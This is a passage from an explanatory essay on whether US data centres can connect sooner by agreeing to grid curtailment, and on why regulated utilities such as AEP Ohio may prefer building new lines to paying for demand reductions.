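Reductions would last about two hours on average, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data centers could unlock 76GW of US grid capacity through optional curtailment*. A data centre could switch to on-site generators, move work to another site or do less of it, as the American Public Power Association notes. Accepting these reductions looks attractive for a developer that would otherwise wait two years for a connection, since at the 0.5% level it would lose less than two days of output a year. However, a sudden interruption may do more harm than the lost hours alone would.

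The total is of little use for judging a particular site, because a limit for a whole region does not show whether local lines can carry the power. The Nicholas Institute, the Duke centre that published the study, calls the total a "first-order estimate". AEP Ohio's studies assumed that there would be enough generation and still found that the utility could not serve any new site without another regional line. According to S&P Global, the study estimates that PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, DC, has room for 18 gigawatts at the 0.5% level, and AEP Ohio's signed contracts alone would use almost all of it.

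Some of the unused capacity also has to cover maintenance, and reserve margins are likely to shrink. The 98 gigawatts are therefore best treated as a way to connect some data centres sooner and postpone new plants, not to replace those plants permanently.

Regulators have begun to act on the idea. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, directed the federal regulator FERC to standardise how large customers connect, though the Nicholas Institute says the initial proposal left many important questions open. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to offer interruptible service to data centres built beside power stations. The Texas law requires large new customers to be ready to cut their power use in an emergency. Google agreed a custom contract with AEP's Indiana utility to reduce demand at peak times, according to EPRI, an electricity research institute.

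### Why a utility may prefer the larger plan

A regulated utility usually makes its profit from what it builds. Suppose it spends $1 billion on a new line, raises half of that from shareholders, and may earn 10% a year on their share. Its profit in the first year is $50 million. If the shareholders would have accepted 8%, the extra $10 million gives the utility a reason to build. Paying a data centre to use less power for 44 hours a year normally earns no such return. *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, 1962) showed that this incentive leads a company to use too much capital when its allowed return exceeds its cost of capital.

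In October 2025 the utility AEP announced a five-year, $72 billion investment plan (AEP, 2025). It expected the assets on which it earns a return to grow by 10% a year and its operating earnings by 7% to 9%. A year later the plan had grown to $100 billion, partly because of data centres. People interviewed for *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) said this model of earning profit from assets complicates efforts to weed out speculative projects. Pomerantz, a critic of the industry, expects utilities to resist any reform that threatens their profits.

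Yet AEP Ohio asked for stricter terms than the regulator approved, which does not prove that it wanted to build less. A guaranteed payment also protects its shareholders, because a regulator is less likely to disallow the cost of a line that a customer has promised to pay for. The tariff discouraged weak projects and reduced the financial risk of building for the rest.

Utilities reply that they are obliged to serve every customer and that running short is far worse than having too much capacity. They can be right. In the earlier example, each megawatt of capacity costs $100,000 a year. If a megawatt-hour of shortage costs society $10,000, as the Ethiopian study assumed, the capacity is worth building if it prevents at least ten hours of shortage a year. If a data centre's minimum payment covers 85% of the cost, other customers benefit if the capacity prevents more than an hour and a half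 of shortage a year.

But this argument assumes that the utility connects data centres before it can supply them. AEP Ohio's moratorium shows that a utility can make them wait. Households then keep their power, while developers lose time and may take their projects to another state. The case for building ahead of signed contracts is much stronger where the law requires a utility to connect every customer immediately than where the utility can refuse, delay or interrupt service to the largest ones.
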